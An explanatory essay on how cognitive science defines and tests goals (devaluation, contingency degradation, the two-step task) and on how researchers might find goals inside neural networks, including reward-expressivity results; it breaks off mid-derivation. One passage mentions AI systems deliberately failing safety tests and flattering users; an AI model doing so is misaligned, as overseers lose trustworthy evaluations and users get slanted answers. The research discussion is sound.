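# How humans represent goals, and what this offers the search for goals in AI systems

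## What a goal is, and what it would mean to find one in a machine

Psychologists use the word "goal" to mean a mental representation of something that a person or animal is trying to bring about or prevent. Cognitive scientists have studied for decades how people form goals, break them into steps, weigh them against each other and give them up. Artificial intelligence researchers train neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units, to play games, write software and carry out long tasks, usually without writing a goal into the network by hand. They now have to work out whether a trained network contains anything that should be called a goal, and how to tell.

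In a much-quoted definition, the psychologists Elliot and Fryer (2008) called a goal "a cognitive representation of a future object" that an organism has committed itself to approach or avoid. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) draws three conclusions from the wording. Because a goal is a representation, a creature that represents nothing has no goals, however purposeful it looks. Because the object lies in the future, goal-driven behaviour is proactive, whereas a reflex only reacts. Because the organism is committed, the representation affects what it does. Elliot and Fryer make this last point causal in a longer passage, reproduced in *On Having a Goal*, which says that the image of the future influences present behaviour. They also complained that psychologists used the word "goal" constantly but hardly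 ever defined it.

*The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* recounts how behaviourists, who dominated much of twentieth-century psychology, rejected "goal" and "intention" as unscientific, and how the cognitive revolution brought the terms back. For an action to count as goal-directed, according to the paper, the agent must know what its actions bring about in the present situation and must choose among them using an internal representation of the outcome it wants. Without the reference to organisms, the common core of these definitions applies to machines too: a goal is an internal representation of an outcome that steers behaviour towards or away from that outcome.

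In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) stress two properties of such representations. First, goals control behaviour rationally. Someone whose goal is to run the Boston Marathon trains, eats well and turns up at the start line, because all of this makes finishing more likely. A mere desire may never affect behaviour, and a habit may continue after it stops serving any purpose. Second, goals combine. "Run the marathon" and "avoid injury" together make a new goal with its own training plan, in which the distances increase slowly. Goals also combine with new knowledge, so a runner who learns that stretching prevents injuries will start to stretch.

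Behaviours do not combine in this way, as an example from Abel and Ho shows. Suppose a rat knows two routes to a big cheese, one where it picks up a small blue cheese on one side and another where it picks up a small pink cheese on the other side. If the rat averages the two routes, it may walk straight up the middle and miss both small cheeses. If it combines the two goals before planning a route, it collects all three cheeses. So a system that has stored only routes should struggle with the compound task, unlike one that has stored goals and can plan.

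### Content, format and role

People who ask whether a system "has a goal" may be asking about the goal's content, format or role. The *content* of a goal is which outcomes or courses of behaviour it ranks above others. Its *format* is how the agent encodes it, for example as a number, a target state, a logical formula or a program. Its *role* is what the representation does in producing behaviour.

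Two goals can share most of their content but differ in format. Abel and Ho compare "eat out less" with "cook at home more". Both call for nearly the same behavior, but the second is easier to plan from, since thinking of one dish is simpler than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid. Abel and Ho borrow the idea from linguistics, where "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" have the same meaning but different syntax.

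Role is the easiest of these to overlook. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes an AI system's believing that a war has broken out from its having a war as its goal, though both states represent the same outcome. According to *In search of a principled theory of the 'value' of knowledge*, people's goals and beliefs are also the same kind of representation put to different uses, because otherwise an agent could never recognise that the world now matches what it wanted. So a researcher who finds "war" or "cheese" represented inside a network has not yet found a goal. The same paper holds that a goal remains a goal while nobody is pursuing it, which is hard to reconcile with Elliot and Fryer's talk of commitment and complicates the search for goals in a network. Chalmers expects currently active attitudes to appear in a network's passing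 activity and dormant ones to lie in its connections, so a search of the activity alone could miss a dormant goal.

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels of analysis that help keep these questions apart. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explains them using bird flight. The *computational* level covers what problem a system solves and what an ideal solution looks like, which for birds is a matter of aerodynamics. The *algorithmic* level covers the representations and procedures that approximate that solution, such as the flapping or soaring of different species. The *implementation* level covers the physical parts, such as a bird's muscles, bones and feathers, or a network's units and their connections. These levels fit goals only roughly, but they are still useful. A goal's content belongs mostly to the computational level, its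 format and role to the algorithmic level, and the question of which units carry it to the implementation level.

The scheme also guards against a common mistake. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) warns that using a formalism does not commit a scientist to any one level. For example, a psychologist may model people's goals as computer programs and predict their choices very well without showing whether people's heads contain programs.

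### Policy, reward and value on a small grid

Much of the AI research on goals uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A five-by-five grid of squares can illustrate this vocabulary. A simulated mouse is in the bottom left corner, and a piece of cheese is in the top right. The mouse can step up, down, left or right, but a step into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Each square the mouse can occupy is a *state*, and each step is an *action*. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used similar grids to test a language model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

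A *policy* is a rule that says which action the mouse takes in each state, such as "go right until you meet the wall, then go up". A *reward function* gives a number to each state or action: here, 1 for the step onto the cheese, which ends the run, and 0 for every other step. *Value* is the total future reward expected from a state. Designers often make delayed rewards count for less, multiplying by a constant γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay:

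total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If γ is 0.9 and the mouse takes the shortest route, a square next to the cheese has a value of 1, a square two steps away 0.9, and a square three steps away 0.81. The starting corner, eight steps away, has a value of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. A mouse that keeps moving to squares of higher value ends up beside the cheese.

The specific reward numbers matter little, because different rewards can produce the same ranking of routes. Whether a mouse receives 100 for reaching the cheese or loses 1 for every step until it arrives, shorter routes rank higher. Abel and Ho therefore treat reward as the format and the ranking of policies as the content. Some rankings cannot be expressed by any reward function of this simple kind.

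Where in all this is the mouse's goal? Not in the reward function, which belongs to the designers. In the standard set-up, as Colas and colleagues note, the agent receives rewards for the moves it makes and never has access to the function that generates them. What training leaves behind is a policy, and a policy can be as dumb as a list with one entry per square: here go right, there go up. No entry mentions cheese. A mouse with such a list reaches the cheese every time and has no goal at all in the sense defined above. Move the cheese, and it walks to the old corner. (Psychologists play a related trick on animals when they make a food worthless and watch whether the animal still works for it.)

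Engineers can also build a goal into an agent. A *goal-conditioned agent* receives an explicit encoding of its goal as input. Colas and colleagues define a goal for such agents as a compact code for the goal, paired with a function that measures progress towards it. For the mouse, the code could be the coordinates of a square, and the function could return 1 when the mouse stands there. The goal is easy to find in this agent because engineers supplied it, but hard to find in an agent that received only rewards and had to learn the rest.

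### Why good behaviour does not settle the matter

Suppose the cheese was in the top right corner of every training grid. A mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that seeks the top right corner would take the same steps and earn the same reward, so we couldn't tell them apart by watching them in training. Their behavior would differ only when the cheese was somewhere else. At least one trained maze agent has failed this way, going to the corner even when the cheese had been moved.

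This is only a curiosity in a mouse, but in a capable AI system it is a safety problem, and Arghal and colleagues give two reasons why studying behaviour may not solve it. An agent may fail because it lacks the ability, so failure is poor evidence that it was not pursuing the goal. More worryingly, a system with the wrong goal could behave well, or fail a safety test on purpose, whenever that served its goal. *Alignment* means making AI systems act in line with human values, and Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, add that they should do so "even when unmonitored". They judge that current training produces fragile, shallow alignment. Systems that learn from human ratings often tell users what they want to hear, and further training on examples of insecure computer code can make a system misbehave in settings unrelated to code. Both results show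 that what a system learns can differ greatly from what its designers meant to teach, though neither proves that a hidden goal is at work.

### Does psychology need the concept at all?

All of this assumes that "goal" names something real inside an agent. In *GOALIATH*, the psychologist Hommel (2022) doubts that his colleagues have justified this assumption. He finds theories of goals often "descriptive and circular". A researcher notices behaviour that can be read as pursuing some outcome, posits an internal goal whose only function is to produce that behaviour, and then cites the goal as the explanation. Other researchers ask people what their goal is and check whether they act on it, but don't say what in the head the answer refers to.

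Hommel suggests that the goal may be mainly in the observer's head. In 1944, Heider and Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and the viewers gave the shapes motives and a story. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg later imagined vehicles made of a few simple parts, wired so that light sets them moving. Onlookers would credit these vehicles with preferences and aims, though nothing inside them corresponds to an aim, and in principle the same could be true of people.

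Hommel does not think they quite are, citing three bodies of evidence. First, people activate representations of an outcome before they act. For example, when a movement will bring up a picture of a face or a house, brain areas that respond to faces or houses become active before the movement begins. Second, people compare what happened with what they expected. Someone who presses the wrong key often presses the right one straight away, and those who do not tend to be slower on the next trial. Third, people behave differently in identical surroundings, which the simpler vehicles cannot do. Hommel admits that a purely stimulus-driven creature could show the first two, so his case depends mostly on the third. Based on this evidence, he minimally defines a goal as whatever lets an agent represent something of the outcome beforehand, register a mismatch between that and what happens, and act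 differently in the same situation.

He replaces the traditional goal with a set of selection criteria, some from biological drives, some from acquired needs, and some from the instructions of the moment. These criteria compete, and the resulting action is a compromise. If he is right about people, and trained networks resemble people in this respect, someone searching a network for a single goal may instead find many weak influences.

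In *The Goal Concept*, Gollwitzer (2018) defends the concept of a goal by pointing to the research it has produced. People brag even though others dislike braggarts, which is hard to explain with theories of the self-concept, on which people try to confirm what they already believe about themselves. Gollwitzer and Robert Wicklund proposed that braggarts have a goal, such as being a great father or a great scientist, feel short of it, and compensate with whatever signs of success are available. This proposal led to experiments that few would otherwise have thought of. When participants who wanted to become successful lawyers or businessmen received fake negative feedback on their aptitude, they compensated by admitting to immoral but successful conduct or by endorsing immoral but effective solutions. People who announced an intention that suited the identity they wanted were less likely to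 carry it out, apparently because the announcement already felt like progress. De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues (2023) similarly object that other psychologists have been too quick to dismiss goals as an explanation of behaviour that looks habitual.

This is a good answer to the charge that the concept of a goal is useless, but it does little to address Hommel's complaint, which is about mechanism. We can predict that people will compensate without knowing what in the brain encodes the goal or how it selects an action. This should be easier to find out in a machine.

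### How researchers look inside a network

A network's *weights* are the strengths of its connections, which are learned during training. Its *activations* are the levels of activity of its units as it processes a particular input. Researchers with access to the network can record every weight and activation and change any of them, which nobody can do with a human brain.

A *probe* is a small model trained to read a given piece of information out of a network's activations. To probe the mouse, one would record its activity on thousands of grids and train the probe to tell from that activity alone where the cheese is. If the probe succeeds on new grids, the activations carry that information. But Chalmers points out that correlations are easy to find, and he separates the information a state carries from the use the system makes of it. A probe can show only that the information is present,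 and the network may never use it.

*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses a particular part of its activity. The researcher replaces that part with activity from another run and watches whether behaviour changes. Chalmers describes a well-known case in which Meng and colleagues used it to find where a language model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They could then edit the model so that it put the tower in Rome and advised travellers to fly there. But the edit was brittle, as the model did not name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome.

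An intervention that changes where the mouse goes may have changed its beliefs rather than its goal. Suppose a patch changes the cheese's position as the mouse encodes it, and the mouse goes to an empty square. A mouse that still sought cheese but had a false belief about where it was would do the same. To show control over the goal, researchers would have to make the mouse seek something else while its map of the grid stayed correct. Chalmers observed in 2025 that researchers doing this kind of work had rarely examined attitudes other than belief and knowledge.

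Changing which goal an agent pursues, by editing its activations or weights, is called *retargeting*. The idea comes from Wentworth (2022), who proposed it in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* as a way to align an AI system. The plan is to find the system's internal concept of what people want from it, find the general-purpose search process it uses to make plans, and direct that search at the concept. This assumes that the network has both. Critics in the comments on the post disputed that it would have such a search process. One argued that a chess engine owes its speed to shortcuts that only help it win, so most of its skill would be useless if its goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. Wentworth had already replied to a similar objection that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. For example, straight-line distance is useful in a maze wherever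 the exit is. Experiments on trained networks can inform this dispute. *Searching for Goals* reports that one small trained agent had reflexes that were at least partly retargetable but no long-range planning to retarget.

Even after a successful edit, people can disagree about whether the edited state is a goal. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, took three criteria from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning. The state must be in place before the action starts, allow different means in different circumstances, and last while the action goes on. They found an encoding in a language model that met the first two. It was readable before the model began a step of a programming task, and when they copied it into a run in another programming language, the model usually carried out the same step there. The encoding also lasts, but the model seems to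 maintain it by repeatedly returning to its instructions and working out what remains to be done. If a goal must be a single state held from start to finish, the encoding is not a goal. According to some theories of human memory, however, people retrieve their goals when they need them instead of holding them in mind throughout, and the encoding would count as a goal on that view.

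## How experiments tell a goal from a habit

A mouse that has memorised a list of moves and a mouse that wants cheese behave identically as long as the cheese stays in the same place and is still worth having. Animal psychologists faced the same problem with rats that press levers for food. A hungry rat may press a lever to get the food, or only because pressing in that box has produced food before. Psychologists call the second kind of action a *habit*, meaning that the situation triggers it because it earned a reward there before, whatever its outcome is now worth.

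### Spoiling the outcome

Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), found a way to tell whether an action is directed at a goal or is a habit. They taught hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them another kind free. Then, away from the lever, they made some rats dislike the food they had worked for, and others the free food, by following that food with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced food. The rats that now disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

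This is the *devaluation test*, and each part of it rules out a simpler explanation. The rats felt ill away from the lever, so they could not connect pressing with nausea. They got no food in the final stage, so they could not discover by pressing that it now disgusted them. Since all the rats had been ill, illness alone cannot explain the difference in pressing. A rat that presses less must have combined two things it learned separately: that the lever brings this food, and that this food is now bad. Abel and Ho regard this ability to combine a goal with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour.

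Adams found a year later that the result depends on practice. After 100 rewarded presses, rats were sensitive to devaluation, but after 500 they went on pressing for food they no longer wanted. Dickinson suggested in *Actions and Habits* (1985) that a rat pressing at a high, steady rate rarely finds out what happens when it stops, so it loses track of the connection between pressing and food. The schedule of rewards matters for a similar reason. Pressing faster brings more food when food arrives after a certain number of presses, but hardly any more when food becomes available only at intervals, and rats trained with intervals are less sensitive to devaluation. However, López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite a study by Colwill and Triola as evidence against the idea that practice turns actions into habits.

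### Breaking the link

*Contingency degradation* leaves the food as attractive as ever and changes the connection between action and food. The experimenter starts to hand out food when the rat does nothing, until pressing no longer makes food more likely. The usual measure of the connection is

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

A goal-directed animal should slow down as ΔP approaches zero, and stop if it becomes negative, because pressing then costs it food.

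Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008), in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*, treat sensitivity to devaluation as evidence that an agent represents the outcome and cares what it is worth. They use other experiments as evidence that an agent also knows how its choices cause outcomes, such as a 1929 study in which Blodgett let rats explore a maze with no reward in it. After these rats first found food there, they went straight to it the next time, whereas rats that hadn't explored the maze beforehand needed several more trials.

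Contingency degradation also tests causal knowledge, but it has a weakness that the devaluation test lacks. The animal still receives rewards during the test and can learn from them. A simple learner that kept separate running scores for pressing and waiting would eventually press less too, without representing what pressing produces. The important measure is therefore how quickly the animal slows down.

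### People rarely fail the test

Experimenters have struggled to make people fail the devaluation test. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had the one early success. They had 31 people press keys for M&M's or corn chips inside a brain scanner, about half of them for one day and the rest for three. The participants then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant, and played again without winning anything. The one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group did not. This fits the *dual-system* theory, according to which repetition gradually shifts control from a goal-directed system to a habit system.

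*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce such an effect, two of them close copies of Tricomi's experiment.

| What people worked for | Participants | Amounts of practice compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock to the wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected one electrode |
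| Avoiding an unpleasant noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| Coins in a computer game | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | A "stock market crash" made some coins a loss |
| M&M's and corn chips | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | Participants ate their fill of one snack |
| M&M's and popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | Participants ate their fill of one snack |

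In all five experiments, people responded less when the outcome had lost its value. In the shock experiment, they responded 74% less to the signal for the disconnected electrode and only 2% less to the signal for the live one. Extra practice made no reliable difference in any experiment. The noise experiment came closest to showing one, but even there the most heavily trained group adjusted about as well as the least trained. De Wit and colleagues suspect that healthy people form habits but override them. The test cannot settle this, because a person who carries on pressing may have a strong habit or weak goal-directed control.

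Two further attempts to repeat Tricomi's result, one at several laboratories and one in a scanner, also found no effect of practice. But both teams noticed that most participants had barely changed their behaviour after devaluation, no matter how long they had trained, and concluded that people could form a habit in a single day. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suggest instead that many of these participants still wanted the food. They knew that nobody would make them eat what they won and that they could save it for later.

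So Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money, and devalued one outcome by making it cost money. Of 107 students, 71 now clearly adjusted. They included 40 of the 52 students who had trained for three days but only 31 of the 55 who had trained for one, the reverse of what the habit theory predicts. People who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant, with a modest correlation of 0.32. The team found the same pattern when they reanalysed data from the two earlier studies, though only barely in the larger one. At least some of the people who seemed to be acting from habit were probably pursuing something they still wanted.

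Contingency degradation has also failed to detect habits in people. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, had students press a key for coins over three days. The students practised for 24 two-minute blocks with one symbol and six with another. Pressing paid off 60% of the time and waiting never did. Then waiting began to pay off 90% of the time, so ΔP (the rate for pressing minus the rate for waiting) fell from 0.6 to −0.3. In the first of three experiments, which had 50 participants, pressing dropped from about 0.9 to under 0.4 times a second for both symbols. The data favoured no effect of practice over an effect by about seven to one, and the other two experiments found no effect either.

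Laboratories may be the wrong place to look for habits, since people there have little to do but think about the task. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, put the task on people's phones. Their 133 participants could open a game whenever they liked to dig for gold worth real money. One day, the game showed a message that their warehouse was full and they could store no more gold. Each visit cost a little gold, so opening the game again that day was pointless. According to the study's statistical model, visits dropped by about 88% in people who had played for only a few days, and by 77% and 72% in two groups who had played for over a week. Practice therefore had an effect, but even the well-practised players mostly stopped opening the game, and a different index, calculated for each person, showed no difference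 between short and long training.

Another approach is to give people very little time to think. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, trained people for six days, over 1,440 trials, and then made them respond on a beep, between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds after a picture appeared. When the correct response to some pictures had changed, people in a hurry often gave the old one. They were right on 64% of the changed pictures and 89% of the unchanged ones, and the gap narrowed when they had longer. When an outcome had instead lost its value, people withheld their response about 83% of the time even at the shortest delays, and more time helped only slightly. Time pressure can therefore bring out a well-practised response, but it does so much more clearly when people must replace one response with another than when they must decide that an outcome is no longer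 worth having.

### Planning on every trial

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that gives evidence about planning throughout a session, without having to make a reward less desirable. Later versions of this *two-step task* present it as space travel. The player picks one of two spaceships. Ship A flies to the red planet 70% of the time and to the purple planet 30% of the time, and ship B does the reverse. On either planet, the player makes another choice and may find treasure. The chances of finding treasure drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

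Suppose the player takes ship A, ends up on the purple planet, which is unusual, and finds treasure. Let every ship and planet start with a value of 0.5, and let treasure move a value one fifth of the way towards 1. A habit learner credits the ship. A rises to 0.6, B stays at 0.5, and the habit learner takes A again. A planner credits the planet. Purple rises to 0.6, red stays at 0.5, and the planner works out what each ship is worth from where it usually flies:

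A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The planner therefore switches to B. If the rare flight brings no treasure, the habit learner abandons A and the planner sticks with it. After a usual flight, both repeat the choice if they found treasure and switch if they did not, so researchers can tell them apart only by comparing choices after usual flights with choices after rare ones. They call the habit learner *model-free*, because it has no model of what leads where, and the planner *model-based*.

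Daw's 17 participants showed signs of both habit and planning. They tended to repeat a choice that had led to a reward, as a habit learner would, but the tendency was stronger after a common transition than after a rare one, as it would be for a planner. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) later argued, in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, that much of the apparent habit came from people who misunderstood the task. With fuller instructions, people behaved almost entirely like planners. De Wit and colleagues also point to studies in which people with higher model-based scores adjusted better after devaluation, while model-free scores did not predict how well people adjusted. The two-step task thus seems to measure planning in people fairly well but habit poorly.

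The task is an imperfect measure even of planning. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed in simulations that an elaborate habit can produce the same choices as a plan. A player could learn the rules "after treasure on purple, take B" and "after treasure on red, take A" by trial and error, because following them brings more treasure. That player would switch after a rewarded rare flight, as a planner does, without considering where the ships fly. Akam and colleagues also found that in some versions of the task, even a basic habit learner can be scored as a planner, because the values it has learned before a trial correlate with what happens during the trial.

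Adding a term to the analysis for whether the player chose the better option deals with the statistical problem. Elaborate habits are harder to rule out. They take practice to acquire, so they are a bigger worry with animals that train for months than with people who play for an hour. They work best in versions where one planet is clearly better for a while and then the other is. In 2021 Akam and a larger group published a version for mice in which the first choices sometimes swapped their usual destinations. Any fixed rule stops working after a swap, while a planner only needs to update its map of where each choice leads.

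### From people to trained networks

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, gave a version of the two-step task to a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from one moment to the next and can serve as a memory. They trained its weights over many episodes with a model-free algorithm, giving it its own last action and reward as inputs, and then froze the weights. The network still adapted from trial to trial through its activity alone and, like a planner, tended to switch its choice after a rare transition that led to a reward.

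This was an early demonstration of an ability researchers now take for granted in much larger networks, which routinely adapt to what they have just seen. Model-free training need not produce a model-free agent, so we can't conclude from how engineers trained an agent that it acts only from habit. But the result doesn't prove that the network planned, either. It had practised one kind of task over a great many episodes, so it might have learned the elaborate habits that Akam and colleagues described.

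A devaluation test would be a natural next step, but nobody seems to have published one for language models or reinforcement learning agents in 2025 or 2026. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes the closest experiment, which tested seven language models. Each model did the same task twice, such as writing an essay or translating a text, with prompts that differed only in what success would bring, for example whose lives it would save. Judges who could not see the promised outcome then compared the results. The paper reports a gap between what the models prefer and how they perform. The gap could mean that the models are indifferent to outcomes, as in a habit, but it would also appear if a model always did its best or doubted that an essay could save anybody. The experiment also did not train an action and then devalue its outcome.

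*Technical Report* (2025) covers something closer to overtraining. Language model agents were given a goal in their system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, but first spent time on an instrumental goal. The longer they spent on it, the more their behaviour drifted from the original goal. The goals they stated also drifted, usually towards a mixture of the two. If the agents had only formed a habit, they would have kept the original goal but repeated the earlier behaviour despite it, so this looks more like a change of goal.

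*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) distorted agents' rewards during training to imitate psychiatric disorders, then removed the distortion. Some agents recovered, but those that had learned to avoid something kept avoiding it, because avoidance kept them safe and they never encountered the evidence that would have changed their behaviour. The paper calls this a self-reinforcing habit, but an agent that plans would also stay away if its belief about the danger were outdated.

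### How to run the test on an agent

Suppose the mouse from the grid now starts at a fork, with cheese down the left path and an apple down the right, each worth a reward of 1. The researcher trains the mouse on both paths, sometimes blocking one so that it learns the other. Spoiling the cheese is then harder than it would be with a rat, which finds out for itself that a food makes it ill. An agent's rewards come from outside, and with frozen weights it may have no way to learn that the cheese has spoiled.

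One solution is to give the mouse an input that measures how full it is, and to reduce the reward for cheese as it gets fuller. The researcher lets the mouse experience being full in other parts of the grid, but never at the fork. Alternatively, the researcher can put the mouse next to the cheese, give it a reward of −1 for eating the cheese, and update its weights, without letting it walk there from the fork. A language model can read that the outcome is now worthless, much as de Wit's participants read about the stock market crash.

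For the test, the researcher freezes the weights, withholds all rewards, hides what lies at the end of each path and puts the mouse back at the fork. A mouse that has stored only a value for each square should still go left. The square beside the cheese has lost its value, but the values of the earlier squares, back to the fork, change only if the mouse walks the path again and learns from it, square by square. A mouse that represents what lies at the end of the path can turn right on its first attempt.

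Some of these tests are easier to run on a neural network than on people. The researcher can copy one network and spoil the cheese for one copy, the apple for another and nothing for a third. Comparing copies saved at different points in training would show the effect of practice. The researcher can also record both which action the agent took and how likely each action was. This could detect weak habits, as in a task from *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, where habits slow people's switching but don't affect their choices.

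A mouse that keeps going left may still have a goal. The devaluation may have failed, which the researcher can check by seeing which food the mouse takes when cheese and apple are side by side, much as Gera and colleagues checked whether people would still pay to collect gold. The mouse may also have forgotten where each path leads. Rafei's participants could name the outcome that went with each picture 93% of the time at the start of the week but only 79% at the end, and those who remembered less seemed to adjust less. Or the mouse may be bad at reaching the apple, which is why Arghal and colleagues tested their agent's basic abilities before judging its goal.

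A mouse that turns right may still not be acting on a goal. A neural network uses the same weights for every square, so punishing the mouse beside the cheese could change its behaviour at the fork by accident. The researcher should check that pairing the same punishment with an unrelated object does not have this effect. Some agents also store old experiences and keep training on them. This training has to stop before the test, or the agent may relearn the route. If the agent met spoiled cheese at the fork during training, it may just have learned the rule "when full, go right", as in Akam's objection. An agent that receives its goal as an input may have only a separate set of reflexes for each goal.

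An agent can also pass the test without planning. It stores a table of which outcomes tend to follow each action, called a *successor representation*, and weights each outcome by its current value. If the researcher spoils the cheese, the agent turns right immediately. If the researcher instead swaps the cheese and the apple, and shows the agent the swap only at the far ends of the paths, it goes the wrong way because its table is out of date. This agent represents outcomes and uses them to choose actions, so it has a goal by the definition used here. To find out whether it also plans, the researcher has to change where the paths lead as well as what the food is worth.

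If the dual-system theory carries over to machines, a mouse with moderate practice at the fork should turn away from the spoiled cheese, and a later copy of it, with much more practice on the same two paths, should keep walking towards it. The order could also be reversed, since Wang's network started with no strategy and came to choose like a planner only through long training on varied episodes. Nobody appears to have compared earlier and later copies in this way.

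## Ways of writing a goal down: rewards, logic and programs

A mouse that turns away from spoiled cheese probably represents the cheese somehow, but the devaluation test doesn't show how. The goal might be a description of a square, a number for each step, or a rule about the whole run. Abel and Ho compare eleven such formats, which they call goal languages. They call a goal's format its *syntax*, which includes the rules for combining goals, and its content its *semantics*. One format is more *expressive* than another if it can produce every ranking the other can, and some more. Four of their entries, applied to the mouse, look like this:

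| Format | Example of a goal | What it makes easy | Expressive power, according to Abel and Ho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target state | "The mouse is on the cheese" | Checking whether a state satisfies the goal; computing values | Same as Markov reward |
| Markov reward | 1 for the step onto the cheese, 0 for any other step | Computing values | The yardstick |
| Temporal logic and reward machines | "Fetch the apple, then the cheese, and never touch the wall" | Computing values, once the agent keeps track of the stage it has reached | Greater, with conditions on order and time |
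| Reward-producing program | Code that reads the record of a run and returns a score | Depends on the program | Greater, with conditions on order and time |

### Target states and rewards

Classical planning programs treat a goal as a condition that each state either meets or fails, so they don't rank the failures. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small grid with one goal square and one square on fire. If the task is only to reach the goal quickly, an agent that walks into the fire and one that never moves fail equally. A reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire makes walking into the fire worse than never moving.

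A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the latest step. This makes value easy to compute. The value of a square is the reward for the best step from it plus γ times the value of the square that step leads to. A computer can therefore start beside the cheese and work outwards, without comparing the 70 shortest routes across a five-by-five grid one by one. Computer scientists call this *dynamic programming*, and many planning and learning algorithms depend on it.

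Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that maximising the expected sum of a reward covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes", an idea known as the *reward hypothesis*. If the reward has to be Markov, even a very small example can pose a problem for the hypothesis.

### A goal that no Markov reward can express

Suppose a conveyor belt carries the mouse back and forth between a left and a right square, whatever the mouse does. On each square it can squeak or keep quiet. The goal is to squeak on one square and keep quiet on the other, and it doesn't matter which square it squeaks on.

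There are four policies. Let SQ mean "squeak on the left, quiet on the right", and name the other three QS, SS and QQ in the same way. SQ and QS are good, and SS and QQ are bad. Let r(L,S) be the average reward for squeaking on the left square, and so on, and let w_L and w_R be the discounted numbers of visits to the two squares. If the mouse starts on the left and γ is 0.9, then w_L = 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.26, and w_R is about 4.74. Nothing the mouse does affects the belt, so these weights are the same for every policy:

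V(SQ) = w_L r(L,S) + w_R r(R,Q)

V(QS) = w_L r(L,Q) + w_R r(R,S)

V(SS) = w_L r(L,S) + w_R r(R,S)

V(QQ) = w_L r(L,Q) + w_R r(R,Q)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so

V(SQ) + V(QS) = V(SS) + V(QQ).

If both good policies had a higher value than both bad ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward can rank them that way, whatever the reward values or discount. Abel and colleagues explain that such a reward cannot make the best action in one state depend on which action the agent takes in the other.

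Suppose that the goal is to squeak on at least one square, so that only QQ is bad. A reward of 1 per squeak puts the three good policies above QQ. But by the same equation, no Markov reward can make the three equally good without giving QQ the same value too.

Markov reward also cannot express "always move in the same direction" on an ordinary grid, where any of the four directions is allowed. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found in nearly every setting that Markov reward could not express some of them. It failed more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They proved that Markov reward fails for some pairs of task and environment. Abel and Ho's informal restatement implies that every finite environment has such a task, which is too strong, because in an environment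 with a single state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action always works.

One remedy is to use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies. In the conveyor belt example, one reward could count squeaks and another silences, with a policy required to total at least 4 on each. SQ scores 5.26 and 4.74, and QS the reverse, so both pass. SS and QQ fail because each scores 10 on one count and 0 on the other.

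### When reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for a Markov reward to capture it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are records of what an agent observed and did, and over gambles between histories. Reward suffices if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

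1. Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: an agent that prefers apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate prefers apples to chocolate.
3. Independence: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
4. Continuity: if a banana ranks between the other two, some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a banana.

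The fifth is new, and they call it temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be two possible futures, u their worth to the agent, and t a step that comes before either. Then

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

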